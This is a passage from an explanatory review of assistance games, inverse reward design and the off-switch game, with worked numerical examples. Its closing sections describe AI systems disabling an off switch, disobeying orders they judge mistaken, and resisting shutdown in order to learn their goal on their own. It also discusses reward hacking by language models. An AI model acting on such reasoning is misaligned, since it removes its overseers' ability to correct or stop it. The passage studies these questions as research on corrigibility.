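The best fixed pair is the one that would have earned the most reward over all T rounds. Setting α to 1 − 1/e gives the 63 per cent target mentioned earlier, which the players reach in the long run if regret grows more slowly than T.

The 63 per cent guarantee comes from the structure of the problem. The assistant's policy is a list of replies, one for each of the principal's actions. Once the list is fixed, it is easy to find the principal's best policy, which is to take the action that leads to the best result for each goal. Choosing the list is harder. Adding an item helps less when the list already serves most goals well, and functions with this kind of diminishing return are called submodular. Known algorithms for such functions can guarantee 63 per cent of the maximum.

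The paper shows that no efficient algorithm can have a better guarantee, because the game is at least as hard as maximum coverage, a known hard problem. In maximum coverage, you pick k sets from a collection to cover as many items as possible. In the corresponding assistance game, each item is a goal, each set is a reply that satisfies certain goals, and the principal has k signals. Choosing the best k replies is then the same as choosing the best k sets.

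The players also have to coordinate while they learn. The principal's algorithm uses past goals to compute a good pair of policies, which it changes only occasionally. The assistant separately learns the best reply to each of the principal's actions and adapts when the principal changes policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4). If they agree on a codebook before the first round, the principal can encode a new policy in a sequence of actions, and the rate improves to T^(1/2), the best possible. Halving the average regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds at the first rate and 4 times as many at the second.

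Unlike the assistant in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, this one sees the reward after every round. It can therefore learn by trial and error which replies work, even if it never identifies the goal. With a real assistant, someone would have to report how well each round went, and the guarantee would depend on those reports being accurate.

The guarantee also requires that the sequence of goals doesn't depend on how the players act, although the goals can change from round to round. Suppose an opponent picks each goal after studying past play, and there are three goals but only two signals. A fixed code that ignores the rarest goal would be right at least two thirds of the time. But the players choose their policies independently, so the opponent can always find a goal that they will get right with a probability of at most one half. They therefore score at least a sixth of a point less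 per round than the best fixed code. With five or more goals and one fewer signal than goals, the same argument rules out even the 63 per cent target.

This condition may be hard to meet in practice, because a person's next request often depends on the last answer, and an assistant can change what people want. The proof uses a worst-case opponent, so ordinary changes of mind may do less damage, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

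### One round of reasoning

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* avoids repeated play by limiting how far the players reason about each other. Its method, pragmatic-pedagogic best response, starts with a person who does the task as if alone. It then works out how a literal robot would respond, which moves a person would choose if they expected that response, and what a pragmatic robot, the one that actually helps, should infer from those moves. Lazarski (2026), in *One Step to Alignment*, a Princeton senior thesis on the same method, attributes the limit on what a literal robot can infer to the assumption that the person acts alone while the robot only watches.

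The result is optimal if the best moves for a person who is teaching are different for every goal and the person loses nothing by teaching. Both players can then act as if the robot had always known the goal. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has, so the robot can do it while working.

The method depends on noise in the literal robot's choices. In the block-building example, a literal robot with a strong initial belief in the L shape finishes the L whatever the person does. If the person expected it to do this every time, neither move would be better than the other, and their choice would reveal nothing more. The method therefore assumes that the literal robot sometimes picks a worse action. For someone who wants the other shape, placing a block at the side then makes the right response slightly more likely, which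 breaks the tie.

A real person may not notice such a small advantage. Suppose the robot's initial belief in the true shape is 0.25, each correct block adds 1 to the reward, each wrong block subtracts 1, and the literal robot has a β of 1. After the person puts a block at the side, the pragmatic robot's belief rises to 0.40 if it assumes the person has a β of 1, to 0.55 if it assumes 2, and to 0.86 if it assumes 5. With an assumed β of 1, it would still build the wrong shape. The less noise the method assumes in the literal robot, the more rational the person has to be, and in cases like this one the required rationality grows exponentially.

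The robot can also be wrong about whether the person is teaching. Suppose a quarter of people want the other shape and three quarters want the L. A literal robot always builds the L, so it is right 75 per cent of the time. A pragmatic robot paired with perfect teachers is always right. But if people ignore the robot, half of those who want the L will put the next block at the side, and the pragmatic robot will build the wrong thing for them, so it is right only 62.5 per cent of the time. The paper argues that pragmatic robots still give people more control, because a person's move can change what the robot does. That seems right for people who know how the robot will interpret them, but for others the extra responsiveness can cause mistakes.

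### Inferring goals from words

People usually say what they want, though often incompletely. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* presents CLIPS, a method that infers a person's goal from both their words and their actions. It assumes that the person has a joint plan for both players, carries out their own part, and mentions some of the assistant's part aloud. For each possible goal, the assistant computes a plan and estimates how likely someone with that plan would be to act and speak as the person did, using a language model for the words. It then applies Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each goal is.

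In one puzzle, the person asks for a red key when there are three, and the assistant works out which one they need. In another, the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the gem they want, so the assistant fetches both. CLIPS also starts with a range of positive values for β rather than a single one, and revises their probabilities along with those of the goals. It can therefore allow for a careless person, but because every value is positive, it can't allow for one who systematically works against their own goal.

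The joint plan covers both players, so the assistant could mistakenly treat its own behaviour as evidence of the person's goal. Suppose the kitchen door is open and the storeroom door is shut. The plan has the assistant stand still with probability 0.9 if the person with the box wants the kitchen, and with probability 0.1 if they want the storeroom. An assistant that starts undecided and counts its own inaction as evidence would assign the kitchen a probability of 0.90 after one idle moment and 0.99 after two, before the person has done anything, and would then have even less reason to move.

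The mistake is to assume that the assistant's actions come from the person's plan. The assistant chose them itself, without knowing the goal, so they carry no information about it. CLIPS therefore updates its belief using only the person's part:

new belief ∝ old belief × P(person's action | plan) × P(person's words | plan)

The assistant's actions still matter because they change the situation in which the person acts. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Tan and colleagues, 2023) models an outside observer watching a team whose members both follow a shared plan. Unlike the assistant, that observer can treat the assistant's actions as evidence of the team's goal.

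On 30 puzzles with doors, keys and gems, CLIPS assigned the true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both words and actions, 0.55 when it used only words, and 0.31 when it used only actions. Human participants averaged 0.67. GPT-4V, a multimodal language model, averaged 0.29, but it is several generations old, so its result is weak evidence about current models. In 25 household tasks, CLIPS again did better with both words and actions than with either alone.

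CLIPS has to list every possible goal, which is feasible with four gems but not with everything a person might ask for. It also never asks a question, because it calculates how well each action would turn out under each goal if the goal were known from then on. On that assumption, there is never a reason to spend time finding out more.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduces open-universe assistance games, which don't need a fixed list of goals. The hidden goal is a set of statements in ordinary language that can grow, shrink and change. Someone might start with "buy cake ingredients", settle on a vanilla cake for twelve, and add "no dairy" only when asked. The reward is the number of current goals the assistant satisfies.

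Nobody can calculate exact beliefs over all possible sentences, so the GOOD method uses language models to approximate them. Separate steps propose sets of goals that fit the conversation, remove those that no longer seem likely, and rank the rest by repeatedly comparing the plausibility of two sets. The assistant then acts on the likely goals or continues the conversation.

A test with 30 multiple-choice questions separates ranking candidate goals from proposing them. Pairwise ranking always found the right answer when it was among the candidates, while asking a model directly succeeded in 56 to 63 per cent of cases. When the system had to generate its own candidates, accuracy fell to 33 per cent, about the same as for the other methods, and better ranking can't help if those candidates don't include the true goal.

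In simulated shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that relied on the conversation or a summary of it. Most of this evidence comes from simulated users and language-model judges. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the method is optimal or that its beliefs converge on the truth.

### From the laboratory to language assistants

*AssistanceZero* ends with a proposal for training language models in which messages would be the actions and a written task description would be the hidden goal. One language model would simulate the person, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained over whole conversations would have an incentive to ask questions early, and it would gain little by fooling the simulated person because the judge would evaluate its work against the real task. For coding, the hidden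 goal could be a set of tests that the finished program must pass.

Suh, Raj and colleagues tried something very similar in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). They gave a simulated user an intention taken from a real conversation and hid it from the assistant. Judges who could see the intention scored the conversation, and the assistant learned from the scores. In one version, an ordinary language model played the user by following instructions. In another, the researchers first trained the user model on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

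They then asked 283 people to compare the resulting assistants. The assistant trained with the role-playing model did no better than the original, winning 51 per cent of comparisons. The one trained with the more realistic simulated user won 58 per cent. In a separate automated test, using a larger role-playing model did not clearly improve the assistant, but using a larger model trained on real messages did. As in Minecraft, the assistant's success depended on how closely the simulated user resembled real people. The gains were largest in creative writing, role play and editing, with no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where the assistant's problem-solving ability probably matters more than understanding the user.

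Two papers from October 2026 develop other parts of the proposal. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) withholds parts of a request and trains assistants to ask about them within a limited number of exchanges. It tests the assistants with real users and measures both the quality of the result and the burden on the user. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user supplies the reward as well as the replies. This worked better than using a separate judge and needed much less computation, but any mistake in simulating what people want directly affects the assistant's training.

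All three papers report research experiments, and none describes a deployed product. Suh and colleagues trained assistants with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Companies may use similar training without publishing it. Public evidence up to late 2026 shows language assistants learning from simulated people with hidden intentions, but it does not show that any widely used assistant maintains an explicit belief about its user's goal and plans its help by solving an assistance game.

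## Inverse reward design: a stated objective as evidence

A principal can also state a goal by writing a reward function, as designers of robots often do. The assistant may still have to infer part of the goal, because the written function may leave something out or reward the wrong thing. In a textbook example, a vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dust tips the dust out to collect it again. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed but incomplete measure of what a person wants leads to arbitrarily large losses for that person.

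In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot should treat the written reward, or proxy, as evidence about the true reward the designer intended. Designers test a proxy in certain environments and adjust it until the robot behaves well there, so the proxy is good evidence of what they want in those environments but may be no evidence about others. In the paper's main example, Alice, an engineer, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava.

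### From a proxy to a belief

The method describes a route ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as how many grass squares it crosses. The reward for the route is a weighted sum of these features, wᵀφ(ξ). Alice has true weights w* in mind and writes down proxy weights w̃. In the training environment M̃, a robot that follows her proxy produces behaviour with average features φ̃. The probability that she would write this proxy is

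P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β·w*ᵀφ̃)

This is the Boltzmann formula again, applied to writing a reward function instead of taking a step, and β now measures how good Alice is at reward design. The proxy matters only through the behaviour it produces in training. If two proxies lead to the same behaviour there, they are equally good evidence. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief in each candidate w for the true weights:

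P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β·wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)

The normalising constant Z(w) sums the exponential term over every proxy Alice could have written. The robot can't leave it out, as a small example shows. Suppose the training map has a dirt route and a grass route, and Alice chooses between two proxies, one for each route. She writes the one that sends the robot along the dirt. The robot assumes a β of 2 and starts with three equally likely candidates for what she wants.

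| Candidate | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Exponential term | After dividing by Z | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prefers dirt | 1 | 0 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| prefers grass | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| likes both equally | 10 | 10 | 485 million | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Without Z, the robot would be almost certain that Alice likes both routes equally, simply because that candidate gives everything a high score.

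Calculating Z exactly is usually impossible, because the robot would have to consider every proxy Alice might have written and solve a planning problem for each to find the behaviour it would produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two approximations. The first sums over a random sample of proxies, and the second sums over possible routes, as in Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy method. In effect, under the second approximation, the robot works out how it would behave in training under the proxy. It then treats this behaviour as β expert demonstrations, where β is higher the more it trusts the designer.

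### Why the robot goes round the lava

Lava never appeared in Alice's tests, so two candidates that differ only in their weight on lava give the same score to everything the robot could have done in those tests. The likelihood and the normalising constant are the same for both, so their relative probabilities don't change from the prior. A proxy weight of zero on lava is therefore not evidence that Alice thinks lava is harmless.

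Suppose the prior gives a 10 per cent chance that crossing the lava reduces reward by 10 and a 90 per cent chance that it has no effect. A detour reduces reward by 2. Crossing reduces expected reward by 1, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, because losing 2 is better than losing 10. Both robots have the same belief, so the caution depends on the planning rule as well as the inference.

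Hadfield-Menell defended this choice on the podcast AXRP. As far as the robot knows, the strange terrain could be a magic carpet that carries it straight to its target, so crossing isn't foolish. A prior that gave enough weight to catastrophes would make an expected-value planner cautious too. In the example, this planner would go round if the possible penalty were above 20, rather than the 10 assumed there. Planning for the worst case allows for catastrophes without requiring anyone to specify that prior precisely.

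In practice the robot samples candidates from its belief and plans for the worst one, so it needs a large enough sample. With 10 draws, there is a 35 per cent chance that no candidate penalises lava, in which case the robot crosses it. With 50 draws, the chance is about 0.5 per cent.

Worst-case planning also requires choosing a zero point for each reward function. Adding the same amount to the value of every route doesn't change which route is best, so the planner can't infer that amount from Alice's choice of proxy. But the amount can change the worst-case plan, because the planner compares values from different reward functions. Hadfield-Menell recalled on AXRP that a first attempt at this kind of planning "totally failed" for this reason.

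The solution is to choose a reference outcome and shift every candidate so that this outcome is worth zero. The choice of reference can change the decision, as the lava example shows:

| Outcome set to zero | Worst case for crossing | Worst case for the detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| an equally short route over dirt | −10 | −2 | detour |
| the detour | −8 | 0 | detour |
| crossing the lava | 0 | −2 | cross |

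In the last row, the detour scores 8 more than crossing if lava is harmful, but 2 less if it is harmless. The robot gives up the reference option only for one that is better under every candidate reward, so whoever chooses which option to score as zero also chooses what the robot does when it is unsure.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. If the starting position is worth zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If the average behaviour from training is worth zero, the robot tries to behave as it did there. The third option measures each route against the others available on the new map. The training average worked best, which they attribute to the training and test maps being similar.

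### The Lavaland experiments

Each cell in the Lavaland grid is dirt, grass, lava or the target. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test maps also had 5 per cent lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often robots entered the lava, comparing one that followed the proxy literally with others that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning.

In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava but its designer had never considered it. A second version tested reward hacking, in which a robot exploits a flaw in its reward function. Two sensors always agreed in training, but in the test, one classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. The training behaviour didn't show which sensor the designer meant to rely on, so the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised. In both versions, the robots that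 used inverse reward design reliably avoided the problem.

Two harder versions had no feature for lava. The robot received 50 numbers from each square, with a different distribution for each terrain. In one version, the designer fitted a reward directly to 1,000 readings from dirt, grass and target squares, and the results were about as good as before. In the other, the designer trained a classifier to label the terrain and based the reward on its labels, and every method did much worse. The classifier was quite likely to label at least one lava square as a target.

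The experiments support combining inference with caution, but they don't show how much each contributes, because no robot used the inference and then maximised expected reward. The researchers also chose their planning rule after comparing several on the two simpler versions, so the results on those versions may slightly overstate how well the method works. And the designer was simulated, so Lavaland provides no evidence about the mistakes real designers make.

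### What the robot assumes about the designer

The robot has to know which environments Alice had in mind. Suppose it wrongly believes that she tested her proxy on a map with lava and was happy for the robot to cross. With the costs above, a β of 1 and a choice between two proxies, its belief that lava is harmful would fall from 10 per cent to about 0.004 per cent. Even a worst-case planner would then almost certainly cross, because its sample would be unlikely to include a candidate that penalises lava. The opposite mistake is less dangerous. If Alice did test on lava and doesn't mind it, a robot that doesn't know about the test will make needless detours.

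Developers often have a record of their test environments. But a person giving an instruction may only have imagined the situation, in which case the assistant has to infer what they imagined. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell compared this to following an employer's instructions, which are hard to interpret without knowing what circumstances the employer expected.

The model also assumes that Alice is approximately rational and that her errors are random. If she makes the same kind of mistake in every design, the robot may become confident in the wrong reward, as with other wrong models of people. The robot can also fail if none of the rewards it considers is close to the true one. For example, if the only features are the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weighted sum of them matches Alice's preferences about the terrain.

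### Is worst-case planning too timid?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Suppose an unfamiliar object has a 90 per cent chance of being gold, with a reward of 20, and a 10 per cent chance of being a trap, with a reward of −5. Collecting it has an expected reward of 17.5, but a worst-case planner leaves it alone. Such a robot could be useless in a world where many things are unfamiliar.

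A less extreme rule is to minimise the largest possible regret. Ignoring the object could mean missing out on 20, while collecting it could lose only 5, so the robot collects it. It still avoids the lava, because crossing has a possible regret of 8 and the detour only 2. Regret compares routes under the same reward function, so the reward functions don't need a common zero. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes recent work that compares regret minimisation with expected-reward maximisation as a remedy for agents that pursue the wrong goal in new situations. But minimising the largest regret ignores probabilities, so the robot would collect the object even if it were almost certainly a trap.

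The robot could also average over the worst part of its belief, such as the worst fifth, a method used in finance. In the lava example, crossing costs 10 in half of that fifth, so the average cost is 5 and the robot goes round. For the unfamiliar object, the average is a gain of 7.5 and the robot collects it. This seems a better rule for both cases, but someone has to choose the fraction, and if the robot averages over the worst 60 per cent, it crosses the lava.

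### Asking the designer for more evidence

None of these rules helps the robot learn what the designer thinks of lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be the main remedy, and several later papers develop this idea.

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) ask the designer to choose from small sets of reward functions. In one example, Alice designs a flight-booking assistant. She penalises price and stopovers, and the assistant correctly picks a direct flight for $7. She also dislikes overnight flights, but forgets to say so because the assistant never wrongly picked one. From the reward function she wrote, the assistant can tell only that the direct flight was best. So it offers her two deliberately imperfect reward functions, one that leads to a $6 overnight flight and one that leads to an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the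 second, which shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

Comparisons between options other than the designer's favourite can reveal much more than the favourite alone. With five proxies, a perfectly rational designer has one of 5 possible favourites, but pairwise comparisons can reveal any of 120 rankings. In simulations, even randomly chosen small questions led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, and choosing the most informative questions helped further. But the answers came from a simulated designer, and the method can't learn the weight of a feature absent from the training environment, so Alice's answers about her original maps can't reveal what she thinks of lava.

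He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, choose new environments instead. Their system looks for an environment where the designer's response would reveal most about the true reward, then asks for a revised proxy that works there. They tested it with 14 robotics experts, who designed rewards for a simulated car that had to change lanes. The resulting cars broke fewer rules, such as those against colliding or leaving the road, than when the system proposed random or especially crowded roads. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In several, the car narrowly missed another vehicle, which broke no rule but was clearly not what the experts wanted. The system can only propose environments that its simulator can generate, so it could propose one with lava only if someone had already added lava to the simulator.

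A designer can also write a separate reward for each environment. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) treat each of these rewards as independent evidence about one true reward and multiply their likelihoods. They tested this with 30 people on a grid and 60 people who adjusted the movements of a simulated robot arm. On average, people took 51 per cent less time than when they had to find a single reward that worked in all the environments, and regret in new environments was 70 per cent lower. The method worked best when each environment contained some but not all of the relevant features.

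These robots planned for the average case under their beliefs, not the worst case. In the grid study, regret also fell when the researchers treated a single proxy for all the environments as evidence instead of taking it literally. The inference can therefore help even without planning for the worst case, at least when training covers the features that matter. But the participants could see the route the robot was supposed to take, which made their task easier than real reward design.

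### Treating every kind of feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the idea to other kinds of feedback. They model a person as choosing an option c from a set C, where each option corresponds to some robot behaviour ψ(c):

P(c | r, C) ∝ exp(β·r(ψ(c)))

To interpret a new kind of feedback, a designer has to specify the options and the behaviour that each one stands for.

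| Feedback | Options | Corresponding behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| comparison | the two routes on offer | the chosen route |
| demonstration | every route the person could have shown | the route shown |
| instruction | everything the person could have said | routes that fit the words |
| proxy reward | every proxy the designer could have written | what the robot does in training with that proxy |
| switching the robot off | switch it off or do nothing | stop or carry on |
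| state of a room | every state the room could be in | what people must have done to produce that state |

The last row means that a robot can learn from a spotless carpet. If people could have taken a short cut across it but left no footprints, they probably prefer to keep off it. For instructions, the formula leads to the same pragmatic reasoning as in the cooking game. A robot told "Do not go into the water" shouldn't simply stay still, because someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so.

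If the pieces of feedback are independent given the true reward, the robot can combine them by multiplying their likelihoods, with a different β for each kind of feedback. It can also choose which kind to ask for. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful once the robot had a rough estimate of the reward. *MAVRL* (2026) uses an approximate Bayesian method to learn one reward function from several types of feedback.

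However, the robot usually can't observe which options a person had. If it assumes that someone could have reached the off switch when they couldn't, it will mistake their inaction for approval. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

### Later methods and language models

Developers who train language models with human feedback have a similar problem, because the reward model they infer from people's judgements is also a proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimisation pushes a language model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data. High scores for these answers may reflect only superficial signs of quality. The answers correspond to lava, except that optimisation leads the model towards them.

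*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a form of pessimism when a system generates several answers and picks the best. It subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward model's score:

cautious score = score − λ × uncertainty

Suppose one answer scores 9 with an uncertainty of 5, and another scores 7 with an uncertainty of 1. If λ is 1, the cautious scores are 4 and 6, so the system picks the second answer. If λ is 0.25, it picks the first. As in Lavaland, the designer must decide how cautious the system should be, and the penalty helps only if the system can detect when an answer is unfamiliar. Combining several reward models is another common safeguard, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why it reduces reward hacking.

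Other recent methods apply to reinforcement learning more generally. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent against a set of plausible rewards, similar to how the Lavaland robot plans with a sample of candidate rewards. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes an agent learn less from rewards that are likely to be wrong.

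*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a hand-written proxy and asks people to compare the resulting behaviour with that of a reference policy. It then corrects the proxy only where the reward was too high. On reward-hacking benchmarks, this worked much better than learning a reward from comparisons alone. The result supports the central premise of inverse reward design, that even a flawed proxy contains useful information about what its designer wants. The full Bayesian calculation has influenced these methods less. They mostly use penalties, sets of plausible rewards or direct corrections instead of inferring what the designer intended.

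## Deferring to a principal who may be wrong or uninformed

Jeon and colleagues treat a person's use of an off switch as evidence about the true reward. An assistant gets this evidence only if it leaves the switch working. An assistant with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't reach the goal once it is turned off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when uncertainty about the principal's goal would give an assistant a reason to leave the switch working.

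### The off-switch game

The assistant is considering one action, which is worth U to the principal. The principal knows U, but the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant moves first and has three options:

- act at once, without giving the principal a chance to object, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- announce the action and wait, after which the principal either allows it, which yields U, or switches the assistant off, which yields 0

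A rational principal allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields whichever is better, U or 0, so it can't be worse than acting or switching off. If the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better on average. The same reasoning shows that free information never hurts a person making a decision alone.

Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +2 or −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.5, and waiting for a rational principal has an expected value of 1. Now suppose the principal gives the wrong answer with probability ε. The value of waiting is then

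½ · 2 · (1 − ε) − ½ · 1 · ε = 1 − 1.5ε

Waiting is worth more than 0.5 only if ε is below one third. It is worth 0.85 with a principal who errs 10 per cent of the time, but only 0.25 with one who answers at random. In the second case, the assistant does better by disabling the switch and acting.

The same threshold follows from what the assistant would believe after the principal pressed the switch. The probability that the action was good would be ε, so going ahead would be worth 2ε − (1 − ε), or 3ε − 1, which is negative if ε is below one third. In general, if an action looks good on average, waiting is better than acting exactly when a press would convince the assistant that the action is bad. A random press, such as a power cut from a lightning strike, would not change the assistant's belief about the action.

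An assistant that is certain of U can't be convinced either. If it is sure the action is worth 0.5, even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the principal will stop it by mistake is a reason to disable the off switch. Sometimes we would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

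A fixed ε makes all mistakes equally likely, but people usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A Boltzmann-rational principal allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)). In the example, waiting is better than acting if β is above about 0.42. At that threshold the principal stops the good action 30 per cent of the time and allows the bad one 40 per cent of the time, so the principal can be quite unreliable and still be worth asking.

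If the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π′ is the rate at which the principal becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and a correction is an answer that overrides the assistant's best guess. The first term is large when the assistant is unsure and the principal's answers depend strongly on the action's value. The second term is the loss the assistant would expect if those corrections were random. If the principal's β is negative, the first term is negative too, so waiting is never the best choice. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to other beliefs and kinds of irrationality.

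Making an assistant more uncertain encourages it to defer, but an assistant that knows nothing about what the principal wants can't tell which action to propose. In a simulation with customers whose preferences the assistant could observe only roughly, it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the quality of its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more deferential but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

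Asking also has to add more value than the interruption takes away. In the example, a rational principal's answer adds 0.5 to the expected value, so the assistant would act without asking if interrupting the principal lowered it by more than that.

### Obedience falls as the assistant learns

In the off-switch game, the principal answers only once. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a principal who gives an order at every step. The assistant, which is free to disobey, treats each order as evidence about the principal's reward function and picks the action that looks best under its current estimate. Milli and colleagues measured the assistant's obedience, the probability that it follows an order, and its "autonomy advantage", the extra reward it earns on average compared with an assistant that always obeys.

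"Should Robots Be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) proves that always obeying is optimal only if the principal is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the best assistant acts on the mean of its belief about the reward parameters. If its model is correct, it does at least as well on average as an obedient assistant, but it can do better only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows an order only when the order is the best available choice. A less rational principal eventually gains more from such an assistant, but the gain takes longer to appear because each order carries less information.

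Suppose the action in the earlier example comes up repeatedly, always has the same value, and the principal gives the wrong answer a fifth of the time. If the principal refuses the action the first time, the assistant's belief that it is good falls to 0.2, and the assistant obeys. But if the principal has already allowed it once, the approval and the refusal cancel out, leaving the assistant at even odds. Acting then has an expected value of 0.5, so the assistant ignores the refusal. After three approvals and one refusal, the assistant still gives the action a 94 per cent chance of being good.

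The assistant is right to go ahead if the refusal was a slip. But if the action is opening a door, the principal may have refused because a child is standing behind it this time. An assistant whose model has no feature for children will mistake this good reason for an error.

In the simulations, too, assistants whose models lacked features the principal cared about were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes earned less than an assistant that always obeyed. Hadfield-Menell reports that, with some positive probability, an assistant with an incomplete model of preferences keeps taking worse actions than necessary however many orders it sees. Extra, irrelevant features were much less harmful. They made the assistant more obedient than it needed to be at first, but it eventually gained the full advantage over one that always obeyed.

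A wrong β can matter less than a missing feature. Maximum likelihood, a simple method, picks the reward parameters that make the observed orders most probable and ignores any prior belief. A wrong β multiplies all these parameters by the same factor, so the same action still looks best. For the theoretically optimal assistant, a wrong β can change which action looks best, because β determines how much weight the assistant gives the orders relative to its prior.

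Milli and colleagues also used maximum likelihood to detect missing features. An assistant that uses this method will obey the first order it receives if some reward function in its model would make that order the best choice. So it can obey the first ten orders regardless, and check how many it would have obeyed if each had been the first. If it would have rejected many, its model is probably missing features, and it should go on obeying. In simulations, this test helped when features were missing and did no lasting harm when they weren't. But the simulated principals made only Boltzmann errors, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't behave like this.

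### Does deference run out?

Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues that uncertainty about people's goals won't make a very capable system corrigible.

The article describes an AI that considers three utility functions, one of which is correct, and has started to pursue the first. It sees its programmers approach the off switch and concludes that the first function is wrong. The other two are now equally likely. Suppose a compromise between them would score 0.4 under either one, and people, who know which is correct, would score 0.7 if they carried on without the AI. Shutting down is then better than pursuing the compromise. But the AI could also avoid being shut down, study people until it knew which function was correct, and then pursue that one. If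 this would score 1, the AI has a reason to resist. It has this reason even before it finishes learning, because it can already predict that it will learn which function is correct.

Convincing the AI that it can't learn the correct function doesn't keep it deferring to people. It defers because it believes that people act on that function, but if they do, it can learn the function by watching them. If their behaviour reveals nothing about the function, the AI has no reason to defer to them, and it would pursue the average of the functions it still considers possible, just as it would pursue a fixed goal.

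Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted a version of this problem. In their game, the principal's decision about the switch is the only source of information. If there were other sources, an assistant might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide whether to act.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, where much of the work on assistance games took place. Its example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't sure what that colour is. The AI would have a reason to ask people about the colour, but none of their answers would make it give up on paperclips.

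One reply to the argument is that an assistant that has correctly learned the principal's goal no longer needs to defer. In the numerical example, the AI that resists shutdown scores 1 instead of 0.7 by the standard people actually care about. The Arbital article accepts that designers could let the AI learn and act on its own if they knew how to write a prior that would reliably lead to the right values, but objects that nobody knows how to write one. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the AI would learn the right values.

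Another reply is that the assistant can ask before it starts, treating "study people, then act" as the action in the off-switch game and waiting for an answer. A rational principal who understood the plan would stop it only if it would end badly. This gives the assistant a reason to wait, provided it thinks its own learning could go wrong in a way the principal would foresee. But it is hard to build an assistant that believes this. As Arbital points out, an AI normally treats an attempt to stop it as more evidence, updates its belief, and then trusts the result.

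### When the assistant's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove an AI system's incentive to defer in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In the paper's example, the system chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. The principal knows θ, but the system considers both values equally likely.

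In one system out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the system calculates the value of the risky option as 2 + 52θ. It doesn't know θ, but by this formula the option is worth either 2 or 54, so the system takes it whatever the principal orders. In the 5 per cent of cases where the system is faulty and θ is 1, the principal's reward is −50, which lowers the expected reward by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected reward is negative whatever the principal orders. An off switch doesn't help if the system can ignore it.

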